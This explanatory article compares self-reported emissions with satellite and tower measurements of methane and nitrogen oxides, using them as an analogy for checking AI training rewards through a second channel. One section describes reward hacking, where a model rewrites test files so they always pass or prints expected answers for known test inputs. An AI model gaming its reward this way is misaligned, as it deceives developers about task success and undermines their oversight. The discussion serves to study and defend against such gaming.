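# Satellite and ambient cross-checks of reported emissions as a model for redundant reward measurement

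## What is being measured twice, and why compare the results?

Two landfills that share a site in northern New Jersey reported 2023 methane emissions of 536 kilograms an hour to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Hallward-Driemeier, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal Landfill Methane Emissions Driven by Temperature and Pressure*, sampled the air from a tower nearly four kilometres away and estimated emissions of 2,700 ± 300 kilograms an hour.

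Governments that limit or count pollution need to know how much each site releases, and they mostly ask the site. The amount a company or government says it released is called reported emissions, or a bottom-up estimate. Scientists can also measure gas in the atmosphere and calculate from that how fast a source must have released it, which gives a top-down estimate. A cross-check compares the two estimates.

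Artificial intelligence has a similar problem. Developers train AI systems on scores that are meant to reflect good work but sometimes do not. One proposed remedy is to score the work twice, by different methods. Regulators and researchers have already compared separate measurements of emissions, where the party being measured often has money at stake.

### Who supplies the reported figure

Regulators require instruments in the smokestack only at large sources, so a good deal of reporting is arithmetic. EPA (2024) gives the general equation:

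E = A × EF × (1 − ER/100)

E is emissions and A is the activity rate, such as tonnes of coal burned. EF is the emission factor, the mass of pollutant per unit of activity, and ER is the percentage that control equipment removes. Suppose a plant burns 1,000 tonnes of coal, the factor is 10 kilograms per tonne and a filter removes 90% of the pollutant. The plant reports 1,000 kilograms. If the filter actually removes only 80%, the plant emits 2,000 kilograms, but the calculation would not show the error. The emission factor can also be a source of error. It is usually a simple average of the acceptable data for a class of facilities, so it can be badly wrong for one plant even when it is right for the class.

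A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) replaces the arithmetic with instruments in the stack that record pollutant concentrations. This is more direct but hardly more independent, because the US rule for units in the Acid Rain Program (published in the eCFR) requires the owner or operator to install the monitors, get them through certification tests and report the data. The rule does address incentives to some extent. An operator that misses the certification deadline must report by other permitted means, one of which is to assume the maximum potential concentration, so a missing monitor does not automatically lead to a low reported value.

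Companies in some industries also choose how to calculate what they declare. Balasus, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite monitoring of annual US landfill methane emissions and trends*, set out the formula for US landfills:

E = (G − R) × (1 − OX) + ID

G is the methane the waste generates, and R is the methane the collection pipes recover. OX is the fraction of the remainder that oxidises as it passes through the cover, and ID is recovered methane that escapes destruction, for instance in an inefficient flare. An operator can meter R but not G. The "generation-first" method calculates G from the decay of the waste in the ground. The "recovery-first" method estimates G by dividing R by an assumed collection efficiency, which averaged 72% across reporting landfills in 2022.

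The recovery-first method can report lower emissions when a landfill's gas collection gets worse. Ignoring oxidation and flares, if a landfill generates 100 units of methane and recovers 72, the method gives G = 72/0.72 = 100, hence emissions of 28, which is correct. If half the collection system then fails, the operator recovers only 36, and true emissions more than double to 64. The method now gives G = 36/0.72 = 50, hence emissions of 14, half the amount reported before the failure.

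Landfills with gas collection must calculate both results, and most may then report whichever they believe represents the site better. The agency writes the formulas, and the operator supplies the data for them. Kuhlmann, Koene and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants* that stack monitors and activity calculations also both rely heavily on operators' data.

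### Measuring from outside the fence

An ambient monitor measures pollution in the surrounding air rather than at its source. The New Jersey tower is an ambient EPA station on the Rutgers University campus, to which the researchers added a methane analyser. They could use its measurements only when the wind blew from the landfill, about 20% of the time. They estimated the landfill's emission rate from the excess methane, the wind and a model of how a plume spreads. The smallest emission rate they could distinguish from background, called the detection limit, was around 150 kilograms an hour.

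A satellite measures the column, the amount of a gas above a patch of ground. TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite, covers the globe daily at about 13:30 local time, in patches as small as 5.5 by 7 kilometres. Balasus and colleagues averaged its passes over a year at a time to estimate emissions from four large landfills in the south-eastern United States. Their estimates were, on average, six times higher than the landfills' reported emissions. Aircraft can carry similar instruments.

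In these cases, someone other than the operator runs the instrument. This gives the overseer a second channel, meaning another route for information about the true outcome.

### What a gap can mean

The gap is the top-down estimate minus the reported figure for the same gas, place and period. Researchers often express it as a ratio, which is about five in New Jersey.

Matching the periods can be hard. At Hail Creek, an open-cut coal mine in Queensland, a team flew instruments downwind of the pit in September 2023. UNSW (2025) gives the result as three to eight times the operator's figure for the 2023 financial year, if the emissions continued at that rate all year. Australia's 2023 financial year had closed in June, before the flights. The comparison also requires both numbers. EPA (2026) describes a pending proposal to end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 categories of source after the 2024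 reporting year, which would leave no reported figures to compare with satellite measurements of those sites.

Even a well-matched gap is ambiguous, because it is a sum:

top-down − reported = (true − reported) + (top-down − true)

The difference between the top-down estimate and the reported figure is the shortfall in the report (true − reported) plus the error in the check (top-down − true). Comparing the two figures gives only this total, and the shortfall can itself come from honest error, omission or falsification.

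The explanation given for the discrepancy at Hail Creek is honest error. In RenewEconomy's *Methane from giant Queensland coal mine could be eight times more*, Stephen Harris, one of the researchers, said that state-wide emission factors do not capture the mine's emissions well. If so, a company could follow the generic method faithfully and still be wrong by a factor of three or more. Glencore, which operates the mine, dismissed the findings, according to Mining Magazine's *Study finds Glencore significantly underreported Hail Creek emissions*.

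The landfill formulas are an awkward case. A company that picks the lower of two lawful results has forged nothing, but it may be gaming the measure, which means improving the result without improving what it is meant to show. Edgeboro, one of the New Jersey landfills, switched to the recovery-first method in 2019. For 2023 that method gave 26 kilograms an hour, against 577 by the other. The neighbouring Middlesex County landfill makes this look less suspicious, because it has used the recovery-first method throughout, even though that method gave a figure ten times higher than the other in 2010 and was still the higher of the two for 2023.

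One operator's choice is therefore weaker evidence of motive than the national pattern. Balasus and colleagues found that landfills with a choice increasingly report the lower value, and that this accounts for the 19% fall in US landfill emissions that the official inventory shows between 2005 and 2022. Still, the choice of formula cannot fully explain the gap between reported and measured emissions in New Jersey, because the highest total that the two landfills could have reported was 1,087, well under half the tower's figure.

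Omission means that gas comes from a source that no report covers. Two landfills near the New Jersey site closed in the 1970s and are too small and old to report. A composting facility and a wastewater plant are also nearby. The researchers drove instruments around the area and put upper bounds of 150 and 200 kilograms an hour on emissions from the composting facility and the wastewater plant, respectively. Even if the tower had detected all of those emissions and the researchers had wrongly attributed them to the reporting landfill, about 1,800 kilograms an hour would still be missing from the reports. The researchers did not set similar bounds for the old landfills, but an aircraft survey of the area detected methane above its noise level only from the reporting complex.

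Nothing in the New Jersey or Hail Creek findings requires falsification as an explanation, though the word "gap" tends to suggest it. A forged number can be identical to an honest number from a bad formula, so the number alone may not reveal which it is. The federal stack-monitor rule forbids operators to disrupt a monitor and thereby avoid recording emissions. That would be tampering, which means gaming by interfering with the instrument, its surroundings, its operator or its data. The ban does not show how often operators break it.

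The check can also be wrong. Satellite estimates of nitrogen oxides from power plants have often been well below the readings of stack monitors. Few plants have reason to overstate their own pollution, and Kuhlmann and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the chemistry assumed in the satellite estimates. The satellite measures only nitrogen dioxide, so the analyst has to assume what share of total nitrogen oxides that represents and how long the gases last in the air. At eighteen plants in Europe and the United States, corrections from detailed plume simulations gave emissions 58% higher than corrections from a global model, and brought the annual estimates to within about 9% of the reported ones on average. In this case the reported emissions served as a check on the satellite method, whereas usually the satellite is used to check the reports.

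A check can also be accurate on the day it is made but misstate emissions for the year. Two research flights over the New Jersey site in summer 2023 agreed well with the tower's readings for the same months but averaged 37% below its annual figure, because emissions there peak in winter. Landfills also vent most when air pressure falls, which tends to bring clouds that block satellites and aircraft. Error in the check can therefore hide part of a real gap as easily as it can create a false one. Results from one site are also weak evidence about others. Róisín Commane, a co-author of the tower study, said in Columbia Climate School's *Long-Term Study Suggests Landfill Methane Emissions Are Far Higher Than Estimates* (2026) that she would be careful about generalising before anyone has tried the method at other landfills.

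### The same arrangement in AI training

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, a program or another AI model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score is called the reward. Like an emissions report, it stands in for something harder to observe, in this case whether the system did what its designers wanted.

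A model learning to repair faulty software might be rewarded for passing tests, which are short programs that run the repaired code and compare its output with the right answer. The model can earn full reward by fixing the fault or, if it is allowed to edit the test files, by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Because the reward is the same, training strengthens the second behaviour as readily as the first, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to cheat.

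This is reward hacking, a form of gaming in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. It is also tampering, because the model altered the instrument that grades it. A model can hack its reward without tampering, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. That is closer to the landfill that picks the convenient formula than to the plant that unplugs its monitor.

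| Role | Emissions | AI training | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters | True emissions | True task success | The fault is gone |
| First channel | Plant report | Training reward | The original tests pass |
| Second channel | Satellite or ambient monitor | Second signal | Other tests, run elsewhere |
| Who compares | Regulator | Overseer | The developers |

The analogy is imperfect. Unlike a plant, which writes its own report, a model does not normally write its own reward, and a model in training differs from a company in other ways that affect how to use a second signal. But in both cases, a gap between the two measurements can have several causes. If the original tests pass and the other tests fail, the original tests may contain a mistake or leave out a requirement, the model may have rewritten them, or the other tests may be wrong.

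### Three conditions

A second channel helps only if three conditions are met, the first being that the behaviour shows up in it. A leak of 50 kilograms an hour would be too small to distinguish from the background at the New Jersey tower, and a summer flight would miss a winter peak. Similarly, additional software tests won't catch a shortcut that affects only cases they never run.

The two channels must also err differently. Both landfill formulas allow for methane that oxidises in the cover. If they allow for too much, both results will be too low, and an inspector who compared them would be wrongly reassured by their agreement. Errors that tend to occur in several channels at once, called correlated errors, make agreement weaker evidence that the results are right. Two automated graders trained on the same flawed examples would pose the same problem for an overseer.

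Finally, the measured party must not be able to influence the second channel. A landfill operator does not run the tower at Rutgers, but converting the tower's readings into an emission rate requires wind data. The researchers discarded readings whenever the wind direction at the tower differed by more than 15 degrees from that at a weather station on the landfill complex. The station belongs to a state network, and nobody has suggested that anyone interfered with it, but the outside measurement still depends partly on an instrument at the landfill.

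## How does a satellite image become an emission rate?

A satellite records sunlight reflected off the ground, and analysts infer the methane emission rate from it. They calculate how much methane the light passed through, subtract the amount that would have been there anyway, and use the wind speed to work out how fast the rest left its source.

### From sunlight to a column

Methane absorbs infrared light at certain wavelengths, and satellites use those near 1.65 and 2.3 micrometres. Sunlight passes down through the atmosphere, reflects off the ground and travels up to the satellite, where a spectrometer separates it by wavelength. The more methane the light has passed through, the dimmer it is at the absorbing wavelengths compared with nearby ones. Under a clear sky, the method detects methane almost equally well at every height down to the surface, where most sources are (Jacob, Varon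 and colleagues, 2022, *Quantifying methane emissions from the global scale down to point sources*).

Analysts call the next step retrieval. A computer model of how light travels through air predicts the spectrum for a given amount of methane, haze and ground brightness, and the analyst adjusts all three until the prediction matches the observation. This often fails because clouds block the light, and water and forests reflect too little of it. Over land, only about 3% of TROPOMI's observations yield a methane column by this method.

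Analysts can simplify the methane retrieval at 1.65 micrometres because carbon dioxide absorbs at a nearby wavelength and varies less from place to place than methane does. They retrieve both gases, take the ratio of methane to carbon dioxide, and multiply it by a carbon dioxide concentration from a model or from other observations. Haze and ground brightness distort both retrievals in much the same way, so most of the error cancels in the ratio. With this method, the Japanese satellite GOSAT succeeds over land about 24% of the time. The method assumes that the carbon dioxide concentration is accurate, which may not hold near a gas flare or another source that emits both gases.

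An error that is the same everywhere does little harm because subtracting the background removes it, and averaging reduces random noise. Errors that vary from place to place are worse. They usually arise because some kinds of ground absorb light in a similar way to methane, so a patch of that ground can look like a plume. In *Surveying methane point-source super-emissions across oil and gas basins with MethaneSAT*, Guanter, Roger and colleagues (2026) checked for this when one image of the Appalachian region seemed to show a release of more than 100 tonnes an hour. They compared the methane map with a brightness map from the same pass, found no matching pattern, and concluded that the plume was real.

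A site's operator cannot access the spectrometer or change the wavelengths at which methane absorbs. Up to this point, the uncertainty comes from the ground, the weather and the analyst's model.

### From a plume to a rate

The clean air above each square metre of ground contains about 10 grams of methane. To isolate what a site has added, analysts subtract this background, which they estimate from air upwind or, as Guanter and colleagues did, from the median of the whole scene. They then decide where the plume ends. *Quantifying methane point sources from fine-scale satellite observations of atmospheric methane plumes* (Varon, Jacob and colleagues, 2018) compares the block of 25 pixels around each point with the upwind air, keeps the point if the difference is statistically significant, and then smooths the outline.

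One way to get from the plume to an emission rate is the cross-sectional flux method:

Q = U × ∫ ΔΩ(y) dy

Q is the emission rate in kilograms per second, and U is the speed of the wind carrying the plume, in metres per second. ΔΩ(y) is the column excess, the kilograms of methane above background over each square metre. It is measured at position y on a line that crosses the plume at right angles to the wind. The integral adds up the excess along that line and gives kilograms per metre of plume. Multiplying by the wind speed gives the kilograms that cross the line each second, which equals the emission rate if the source is steady.

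The integrated mass method uses the whole plume instead of a slice:

Q = U × M / L

M is the total excess mass in the plume in kilograms, L is the plume's length in metres, and U is again an effective wind speed. Suppose a plume contains 1,000 kg of excess methane and is 3 km long, and the effective wind is 3 m/s. Gas takes 1,000 seconds to travel the length of the plume, so the image contains the last 1,000 seconds of emissions. The source is therefore releasing 1 kg/s, or 3.6 tonnes an hour. (The cross-sectional method agrees: an average slice of this plume holds a third of a kilogram per metre, and it moves at 3 m/s.)

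Because the estimate is proportional to the effective wind speed U, any percentage error in U produces the same percentage error in the estimate. If the analyst uses 3.9 m/s when the effective wind was 3 m/s, the estimate becomes 1.3 kg/s, or about 4.7 tonnes an hour, which is 30% too high. Jacob and colleagues give 30% as the precision that wind uncertainty typically allows.

Turbulence spreads the gas in a real plume in every direction, so the plume has no clear length and no single speed. Varon and colleagues therefore treat U and L as "operational parameters". They take L as the square root of the plume's area and find U by calibration. They simulated plumes with known emission rates under 15 sets of weather conditions, which gave 3,600 snapshots. They used two-thirds of the snapshots to work out which value of U gave the correct emission rate for a given wind speed at a height of 10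 metres, and tested the result on the rest. A different definition of L would need a different U, so combining one study's plume length with another's wind formula would be a mistake.

In the calibration, U for the integrated mass method rose only with the logarithm of the wind speed at 10 metres, so an error in that wind speed causes a smaller percentage error in the emission rate. For the cross-sectional method, U was 1.3 to 1.5 times the wind speed at 10 metres, so the percentage error in the emission rate is the same as in the wind speed.

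Satellites cannot measure the wind in a plume, as an aircraft flying through it can, so analysts without a wind gauge at the site use a weather database. Varon and colleagues compared one such database, whose cells are about 25 km across, with readings from ten US airports. They estimated that relying on it would add an error of 15–50% to the integrated mass method and 30–65% to the cross-sectional method, with the largest errors in light winds. Light winds also make plumes easier to see, because the gas disperses less, so the most visible plumes can have the most uncertain emission rates.

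A wind gauge beside the source would be more accurate than a weather database, but it would make the estimate depend partly on an instrument at the site, as the weather station did at the New Jersey landfills. A single polluter has little influence over a weather database. The plume's shape may remove the need for separate wind data, since strong winds produce long, thin plumes and weak winds produce short, stubby ones. Jacob and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to estimate emission rates from plume shape alone, with a mean precision of 17% on simulated aircraft images. When they wrote, nobody had applied it to satellite images.

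Researchers can test the whole process by releasing methane at a metered rate and asking different teams to estimate it. *Recent insights from methane emissions studies*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes such a trial at five sites, with instruments on satellites, aircraft, drones and the ground. The results differed by up to a factor of ten. This is a good reason not to treat a single estimate as the truth, although the range covers every type of instrument and isn't the error of a typical satellite estimate.

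### Extra steps for nitrogen oxides

Methane lasts for about nine years in the atmosphere, so hardly any disappears while a plume crosses an image. Emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) are harder to estimate because the satellite detects only nitrogen dioxide, by the visible light that gas absorbs. Most NOx leaves a smokestack as nitric oxide, much of which turns into nitrogen dioxide in the air. Further reactions then remove both gases within hours.

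The retrieval also needs an assumption about how the nitrogen dioxide is distributed with height. TROPOMI's standard product takes this from a global model with cells roughly 100 km across, far too coarse to resolve the plume of one power plant. Beirle, Borger and Dörner (2021), in *Catalog of NOx emissions from point sources*, found that their estimates for 451 locations were generally too low, by a factor of about two and in extreme cases up to eight, mainly because the satellite columns missed much of the nitrogen dioxide near the ground. Kuhlmann and colleagues, whose comparison with stack monitors came up earlier, add the plume to the assumed height profile and recalculate the columns, which in one example raised them by 30–40% at the plume's centre.

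They then use an extended version of the cross-sectional formula:

Q = (f / D) × U × q, where D = exp(−x / (U × τ))

Here q is the nitrogen dioxide in each metre of plume, the same integral as before, and f is the ratio of total NOx to nitrogen dioxide. D is the fraction of the NOx that remains after travelling x metres from the stack, and τ is the chemical lifetime of NOx in seconds.

In a wind of 5 m/s, the gas takes an hour to reach a point 18 km downwind. For gas of that age, Kuhlmann and colleagues' formula for f, derived from detailed simulations of the German power plant Jänschwalde, gives about 1.5. With their lifetime of 2.5 hours, D is 0.67 and the correction f/D is 2.2, so more than half of the final estimate comes from the correction for chemistry rather than from the nitrogen dioxide that the satellite detected. Earlier work by Beirle and colleagues assumed a lifetime of 4 hours,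 which would make the correction 1.9. In simulations of Jänschwalde and a Polish plant, the lifetime ranged from 1 to 5 hours, which corresponds to corrections from 4.0 down to 1.8 at the same point.

The calculation now uses wind speed twice, because wind speed also determines how old the gas is. In light winds the correction factor can exceed 3, and Kuhlmann and colleagues discard estimates for winds below 2 m/s.

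Overlapping plumes from neighbouring sources can also distort the estimate. The Hunter power plant in Utah is about 25 km from another plant, Huntington. On one day their plumes overlapped, and the calculation treated Huntington's fresh emissions as older gas that had already partly decayed. The resulting estimate was 36.7 kilotonnes a year, more than twice the two plants' combined reported emissions. Someone who saw only those two numbers might accuse the plants of hiding more than half their emissions.

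### Which instruments measure what

Most methane plumes from single sites are less than a kilometre long and would fit inside one TROPOMI pixel. Satellite operators therefore choose between covering a wide area and picking out individual facilities. *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (Duren, Cusworth and colleagues, 2025) gives the specifications of the two imagers in the table below, and Guanter and colleagues give those of the two mappers.

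| Instrument | Pixel size for methane | Coverage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 5.5 × 7 km | The globe, daily | Totals for regions and countries |
| MethaneSAT | 100 × 400 m | Selected areas, in strips about 200 km wide | Totals for oil and gas basins, plus large single sources |
| GHGSat | 25 × 25 m | Selected scenes of about 12 × 12 km | Single facilities |
| Tanager-1 | 30 × 30 m | Selected strips about 19 km wide | Single facilities |

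MethaneSAT, which the Environmental Defense Fund developed with partners, operated from March 2024 until its controllers lost contact with it in June 2025. The company GHGSat sells observations from its fleet, which the IEA now puts at 14 satellites. Planet Labs operates Tanager-1, and the non-profit Carbon Mapper publishes emission estimates from its images. In good conditions, imagers such as GHGSat's satellites and Tanager-1 can detect a source emitting very roughly 100 kilograms an hour and trace it to a facility or even a piece of equipment. They are poor at measuring gas that seeps from a wide area or from thousands of small leaks. Duren and colleagues therefore present the imagers as a complement to the mappers.

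### Estimating a whole region

An oil basin may contain thousands of sources whose plumes are too weak to outline. If 5 tonnes of methane an hour escaped evenly from a square 100 km across in a light breeze, the methane concentration in the air column would rise by only about 2 parts per billion, against a background of roughly 1,850. The noise in a single TROPOMI observation is about 14 parts per billion, so analysts combine many observations and use a method called regional inversion.

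They start with a prior, which is a map of expected emissions and is normally a bottom-up inventory. An atmospheric model, driven by weather data, calculates the columns that those emissions would produce. The analysts then adjust the emissions until the calculated columns fit the observed ones, with a penalty for moving too far from the prior. For a single cell of the map, they choose the emission rate x that minimises:

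J(x) = (x − x₀)² / s₀² + (y − Kx)² / s₁²

The prior emission rate is x₀, with uncertainty s₀, and the observed column excess is y, with uncertainty s₁. K is the column excess that the atmospheric model predicts per unit of emissions. A real inversion covers hundreds or thousands of cells, so it uses vectors and matrices instead of single numbers.

The answer for one cell is a weighted average:

x = a × (y / K) + (1 − a) × x₀

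The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when the observations are precise and the prior is uncertain. Suppose the estimate from observations alone is 200 tonnes an hour and the inventory figure is 100. If a is 0.8, the result is 180, and halving the inventory figure to 50 lowers it only to 170. If a is 0.2, the same change lowers the result from 120 to 80. In a cloudy region with few good observations, a top-down estimate can therefore mostly reflect the inventory.

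Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, applied a version of this method to MethaneSAT data, with cells 4 km across. Their model traces air backwards from each observation for up to 28 hours and assumes that emissions were constant over that time. It also estimates the background and allows for sources up to 300 km outside the image, whose gas the wind may carry in. They added 20% to the uncertainty to allow for errors in the weather data. For oil and gas in the Permian basin, in Texas and New Mexico, they estimated 408 tonnes an hour, with a 95% range of 303 to 516. *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions from the Permian* (2025) used TROPOMI data and cells 25 km across, and estimated 4.0 ± 1.1 million tonnes a year for 2019–2023, or about 460 tonnes an hour. The ranges largely overlap, though the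 MethaneSAT observations are from 2024 and 2025.

A polluter does not influence the atmospheric model, but its reports can influence the prior. For example, US landfills' own figures feed into the national inventory, and analysts often use national inventories as priors. Good observations reduce that influence on a region's total emissions, but they reduce it much less when the analyst divides the total among industries, because methane molecules from gas wells and cows look the same in satellite measurements.

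Williams and colleagues divide each cell's emissions among sources mostly in proportion to existing inventories, supplemented by plumes that Carbon Mapper has traced to particular sources. Suppose a cell emits 10 tonnes an hour, 8 of them from oil and gas, but the inventories attribute only half of the cell's emissions to that industry. The inversion could get the total right and still assign oil and gas only 5 tonnes an hour.

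## Which unreported gas releases have atmospheric measurements exposed?

In February 2026 the MethaneSAT team released estimates, based on satellite observations from May 2024 to June 2025, for 45 regions that together account for half of the world's onshore oil and gas production. The team estimated that oil and gas emissions in these regions were 50% higher overall than in two widely cited inventories, the EPA's and a European research database called EDGAR.

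The inventories were wrong in both directions. Measured emissions were three times the inventory figure where gas supplied at least a fifth of the energy produced, but on average 30% below it where oil dominated. The overestimates suggest that companies hiding their leaks was not the only problem, since hidden leaks would make the inventories too low.

Companies do not write these inventories. EDGAR relies on general emission factors, and the EPA compiles its national inventory itself, partly from data that companies report. A measurement far above EDGAR's estimate is good evidence that the emission factors or activity data are wrong for that place, but it does little to show that anyone lied.

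### The Permian basin

The largest discrepancy in the United States was in the Permian basin of Texas and New Mexico. Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field* reported a satellite estimate of 410 tonnes of methane an hour, compared with the EPA's 104. The peer-reviewed estimate by Williams and colleagues, given earlier, is almost the same as the satellite figure, and even the bottom of its 95% range is nearly three times the EPA's.

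In March 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse opened an inquiry and wrote to eight producers. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's announcement, *Recent satellite data show methane emissions four times higher than industry reports*, treats the inventory as a record of what companies declare. The letter to one of the producers, EOG Resources, describes the inventory more carefully, as "informed by industry-reported data" (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026).

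The EPA's press office correctly told Gizmodo that the satellite data do not overlap in time with any methane data the agency has published. Williams and colleagues had to use the EPA's figures for 2020, and oil and gas production has grown since then. *Satellite-derived methane emissions reveal persistent gaps in global oil and gas mitigation*, by Omara, Williams and colleagues, addresses the same problem in 34 regions by scaling countries' 2020 figures in line with production, which raises the regions' combined inventory by about 25%. A correction of that size in the Permian would reduce the ratio from about four to about three.

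Data from a different satellite better address the EPA's objection. *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions from the Permian*, the TROPOMI study that estimated about 460 tonnes an hour, covers 2019 to 2023 and found little change from year to year. That period includes 2020, the year the inventory covers, so the gap existed then too. Some earlier satellite studies of 2019 and 2020 found lower emissions than MethaneSAT did, so the mismatch in dates may explain part of the difference, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

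The industry's replies mostly did not address the total. In the Inside Climate News article *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, said the industry was working every day to reduce emissions. In a second article, *Senator Launches Investigation Into Methane Pollution in the Permian Basin*, EOG pointed to its sustainability report, which puts its methane emissions at 0.04% of gas production. MethaneSAT's figure for the whole basin was 2.4% of marketed gas. Both figures could be true, since one company may leak far less than its neighbours. The satellite's regional totals cannot show whether EOG does, because different companies' wells and pipelines are mixed together.

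S&P Global Energy, a research firm, gave the same outlet a more substantial explanation, that the discrepancy comes from how the EPA requires companies to report. The method would then be at fault, and the pattern within the basin is consistent with that. Williams and colleagues estimated emissions at about ten times the EPA's figure in Reeves County, Texas, but only about twice the EPA's figure in Eddy and Lea counties, across the border in New Mexico. New Mexico requires operators to capture 98% of their gas by the end of 2026, and Texas has no such rule. The share of marketed gas that escaped was 1.3% on the New Mexico side and 3.1% on the Texas side. An inventory that applied similar emission factors to both states would miss much more gas in Texas, even if every operator reported honestly.

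There is also some evidence that operators in New Mexico failed to report leaks. Two campaign groups, Gas Leaks Project and Earthworks, counted 166 major leaks at 121 of the state's oil and gas facilities between January 2025 and April 2026. State rules and permits require operators to report these leaks, but few appear to have reached the state's records, according to SEJ's *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks at New Mexico Oil and Gas* (2026). An image of a plume can't show whether the operators knew about a leak, so it can't establish whether they concealed it.

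### How much weight the satellite can bear

MethaneSAT's totals depend less on inventories than many satellite estimates do. Its analysts relied on the instrument's precision, rather than an inventory, to locate emissions within a region. They needed inventories only to divide the total among industries.

The method may overestimate emissions. The calculation does not allow negative emissions, so errors in the wind data that would otherwise partly cancel can add small amounts of false methane across the map. Williams and colleagues expect this to contribute less than 15%. Most of it is attributed to farming, because the inventories spread farm emissions over wide areas, and the team advises caution about its figures for sources other than oil and gas.

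The sampling is also limited. The journal paper's estimates for six regions rest on 33 scenes, each covering at most little more than a day, and the satellite passed only in daylight. The researchers checked that removing any one scene made little difference, and they used TROPOMI data to look for seasonal bias. They estimated, for example, that the timing of their scenes could make the total for California's San Joaquin region about 10% too low.

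San Joaquin is also where the choice of inventory matters most. In a later analysis of eight scenes, *MethaneSAT data analysis of oil and gas methane emissions*, Williams, MacKay and colleagues put the region's total at 142 tonnes an hour. That is about twice the EPA's figure, but EDGAR's figure is 2.2 times the satellite estimate. Comparing the satellite estimate with the EPA inventory would therefore suggest that half the methane was unreported, while comparing it with EDGAR would suggest that the inventory listed more than twice the actual amount.

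| Region | Sources counted | Satellite estimate, tonnes an hour (95% range) | Inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permian, US | Oil and gas | 408 (303–516) | EPA: about a quarter of the satellite estimate |
| San Joaquin, US | All | 142 (104–181) | EPA: about half; EDGAR: 2.2 times as much |
| Amu Darya, Turkmenistan | All | 188 (141–239) | EDGAR: 22; CAMS, another global inventory: 33 |
| Zagros Foldbelt, Iran and Iraq | All | 251 (189–321) | EDGAR: similar, or higher in places |

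The San Joaquin estimates also show how uncertain the division of emissions among industries can be. The journal paper attributed 30 of 127 tonnes an hour to oil and gas, while the later analysis attributed 18 of 142. The ranges overlap, so neither figure refutes the other, but any accusation against the region's oil companies would depend on which figure was used.

The evidence that the inventory underestimates emissions is strongest in Turkmenistan. Carbon Mapper's images of individual plumes, adjusted for how often each source was emitting, account for 20 tonnes of methane an hour in the Amu Darya region. EDGAR's total for the region is only 22 tonnes an hour, which also has to cover farms, landfills and every leak too small to image. This comparison doesn't depend on MethaneSAT. It doesn't show whether the inventory used unsuitable emission factors or lacked data on particular sites.

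The satellite belongs to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the environmental group behind the $88 million project. EDF wants tighter limits on methane, so a high estimate suits it, just as a low one suits an operator. That is less worrying because its results agree closely with several independent satellite estimates and include findings that don't help a campaign for tighter limits, such as the low emissions in oil-dominated basins. Rob Jackson, an earth scientist at Stanford who was not involved, made a fairer complaint. He told Inside Climate News that the February release gave a single figure for each basin's emissions intensity, with no range. He also said that the results matched more than a decade of earlier research.

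Nobody can repeat the survey with the same instrument. Futurism reported that the satellite was supposed to work for at least five years, but it stopped responding on 20 June 2025, after 15 months. Controllers tried nearly 400 times to reach it over the next three weeks. Photographs from orbit showed it intact but pointing the wrong way. According to MethaneSAT, investigators traced the failure to either the flight computer or the power system but could not establish the specific cause. The team had only begun to observe offshore fields, so the assessment leaves out Qatar, one of the largest gas exporters. It also cannot show whether emissions in any basin have since risen or fallen.

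### Rare large leaks and common small ones

Aircraft surveys had found a similar shortfall in the United States before MethaneSAT's results appeared. Sherwin, Rutherford, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, combined 15 campaigns over six regions that produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Aircraft miss small leaks, so the researchers estimated those by simulation and added them to the measured emissions. They concluded that 2.95% of the gas produced in the six regions escaped (95% range 2.79% to 3.14%), roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory.

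Individual regions ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%, so the average depends heavily on which regions a survey includes. In 2023, EDF flew MethaneSAT's technology on an aircraft called MethaneAIR over 12 basins that produce about 70% of US onshore oil and gas. EDF reported a loss rate of 1.6%, a little over half of Sherwin and colleagues' figure, and total emissions of about 860 tonnes an hour, more than four times the EPA's estimate. Both surveys found that the EPA's inventory is several times too low.

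Sherwin and colleagues also found that in 11 of the 15 campaigns, fewer than 2% of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. This helps to explain the error, because an emission factor based on a small sample of sites will often leave out all of the worst emitters.

An emissions inventory can be wrong by a factor of three or more even when every operator is honest. Suppose a field has 1,000 sites, of which 995 leak 1 kilogram an hour and five leak 500, for a total of 3,495 kilograms an hour. An agency measures 50 sites at random to work out its emission factor. There is about a 77% chance that it misses all five large leaks and estimates 1,000 kilograms an hour for the field, less than a third of the true figure. If the sample includes one large leak, the estimate is almost 11,000, about three times too high.

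Other evidence suggests that smaller leaks play a greater role. The IEA describes a study that kept fixed monitors at 940 oil and gas facilities in seven US basins. It attributed 80–90% of the methane to releases below 100 kilograms an hour, the threshold above which the EPA calls a source a super-emitter. In New Mexico's part of the Permian, by contrast, an aerial survey attributed about half of all emissions to super-emitters, with a range of 37% to 73%. The results may differ because facilities with continuous monitors are better run than most, or because the 940 sites included few of the rare, very large emitters. MethaneSAT's results suggest that emission factors could also easily be wrong for sources in low-producing areas. In eight large US basins, areas responsible for less than 7% of production accounted for 40% of emissions from the production areas, and Jackson points out that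 wells producing little tend to be old and leaky.

Operators can also easily miss large leaks. In a study of GHGSat satellite observations, oil and gas sites were emitting only about 15% of the time, so a crew that inspected a site twice a year could honestly find nothing. According to a United Nations report quoted in Energi Media's *Fossils' response to methane leaks improves too slowly*, oil and gas companies in a voluntary UN programme are replacing calculated figures with measured ones and "uncovering previously undetected emissions". These companies had probably missed the leaks, since a company trying to hide leaks it knew about would have little reason to look for them and add them to its own total.

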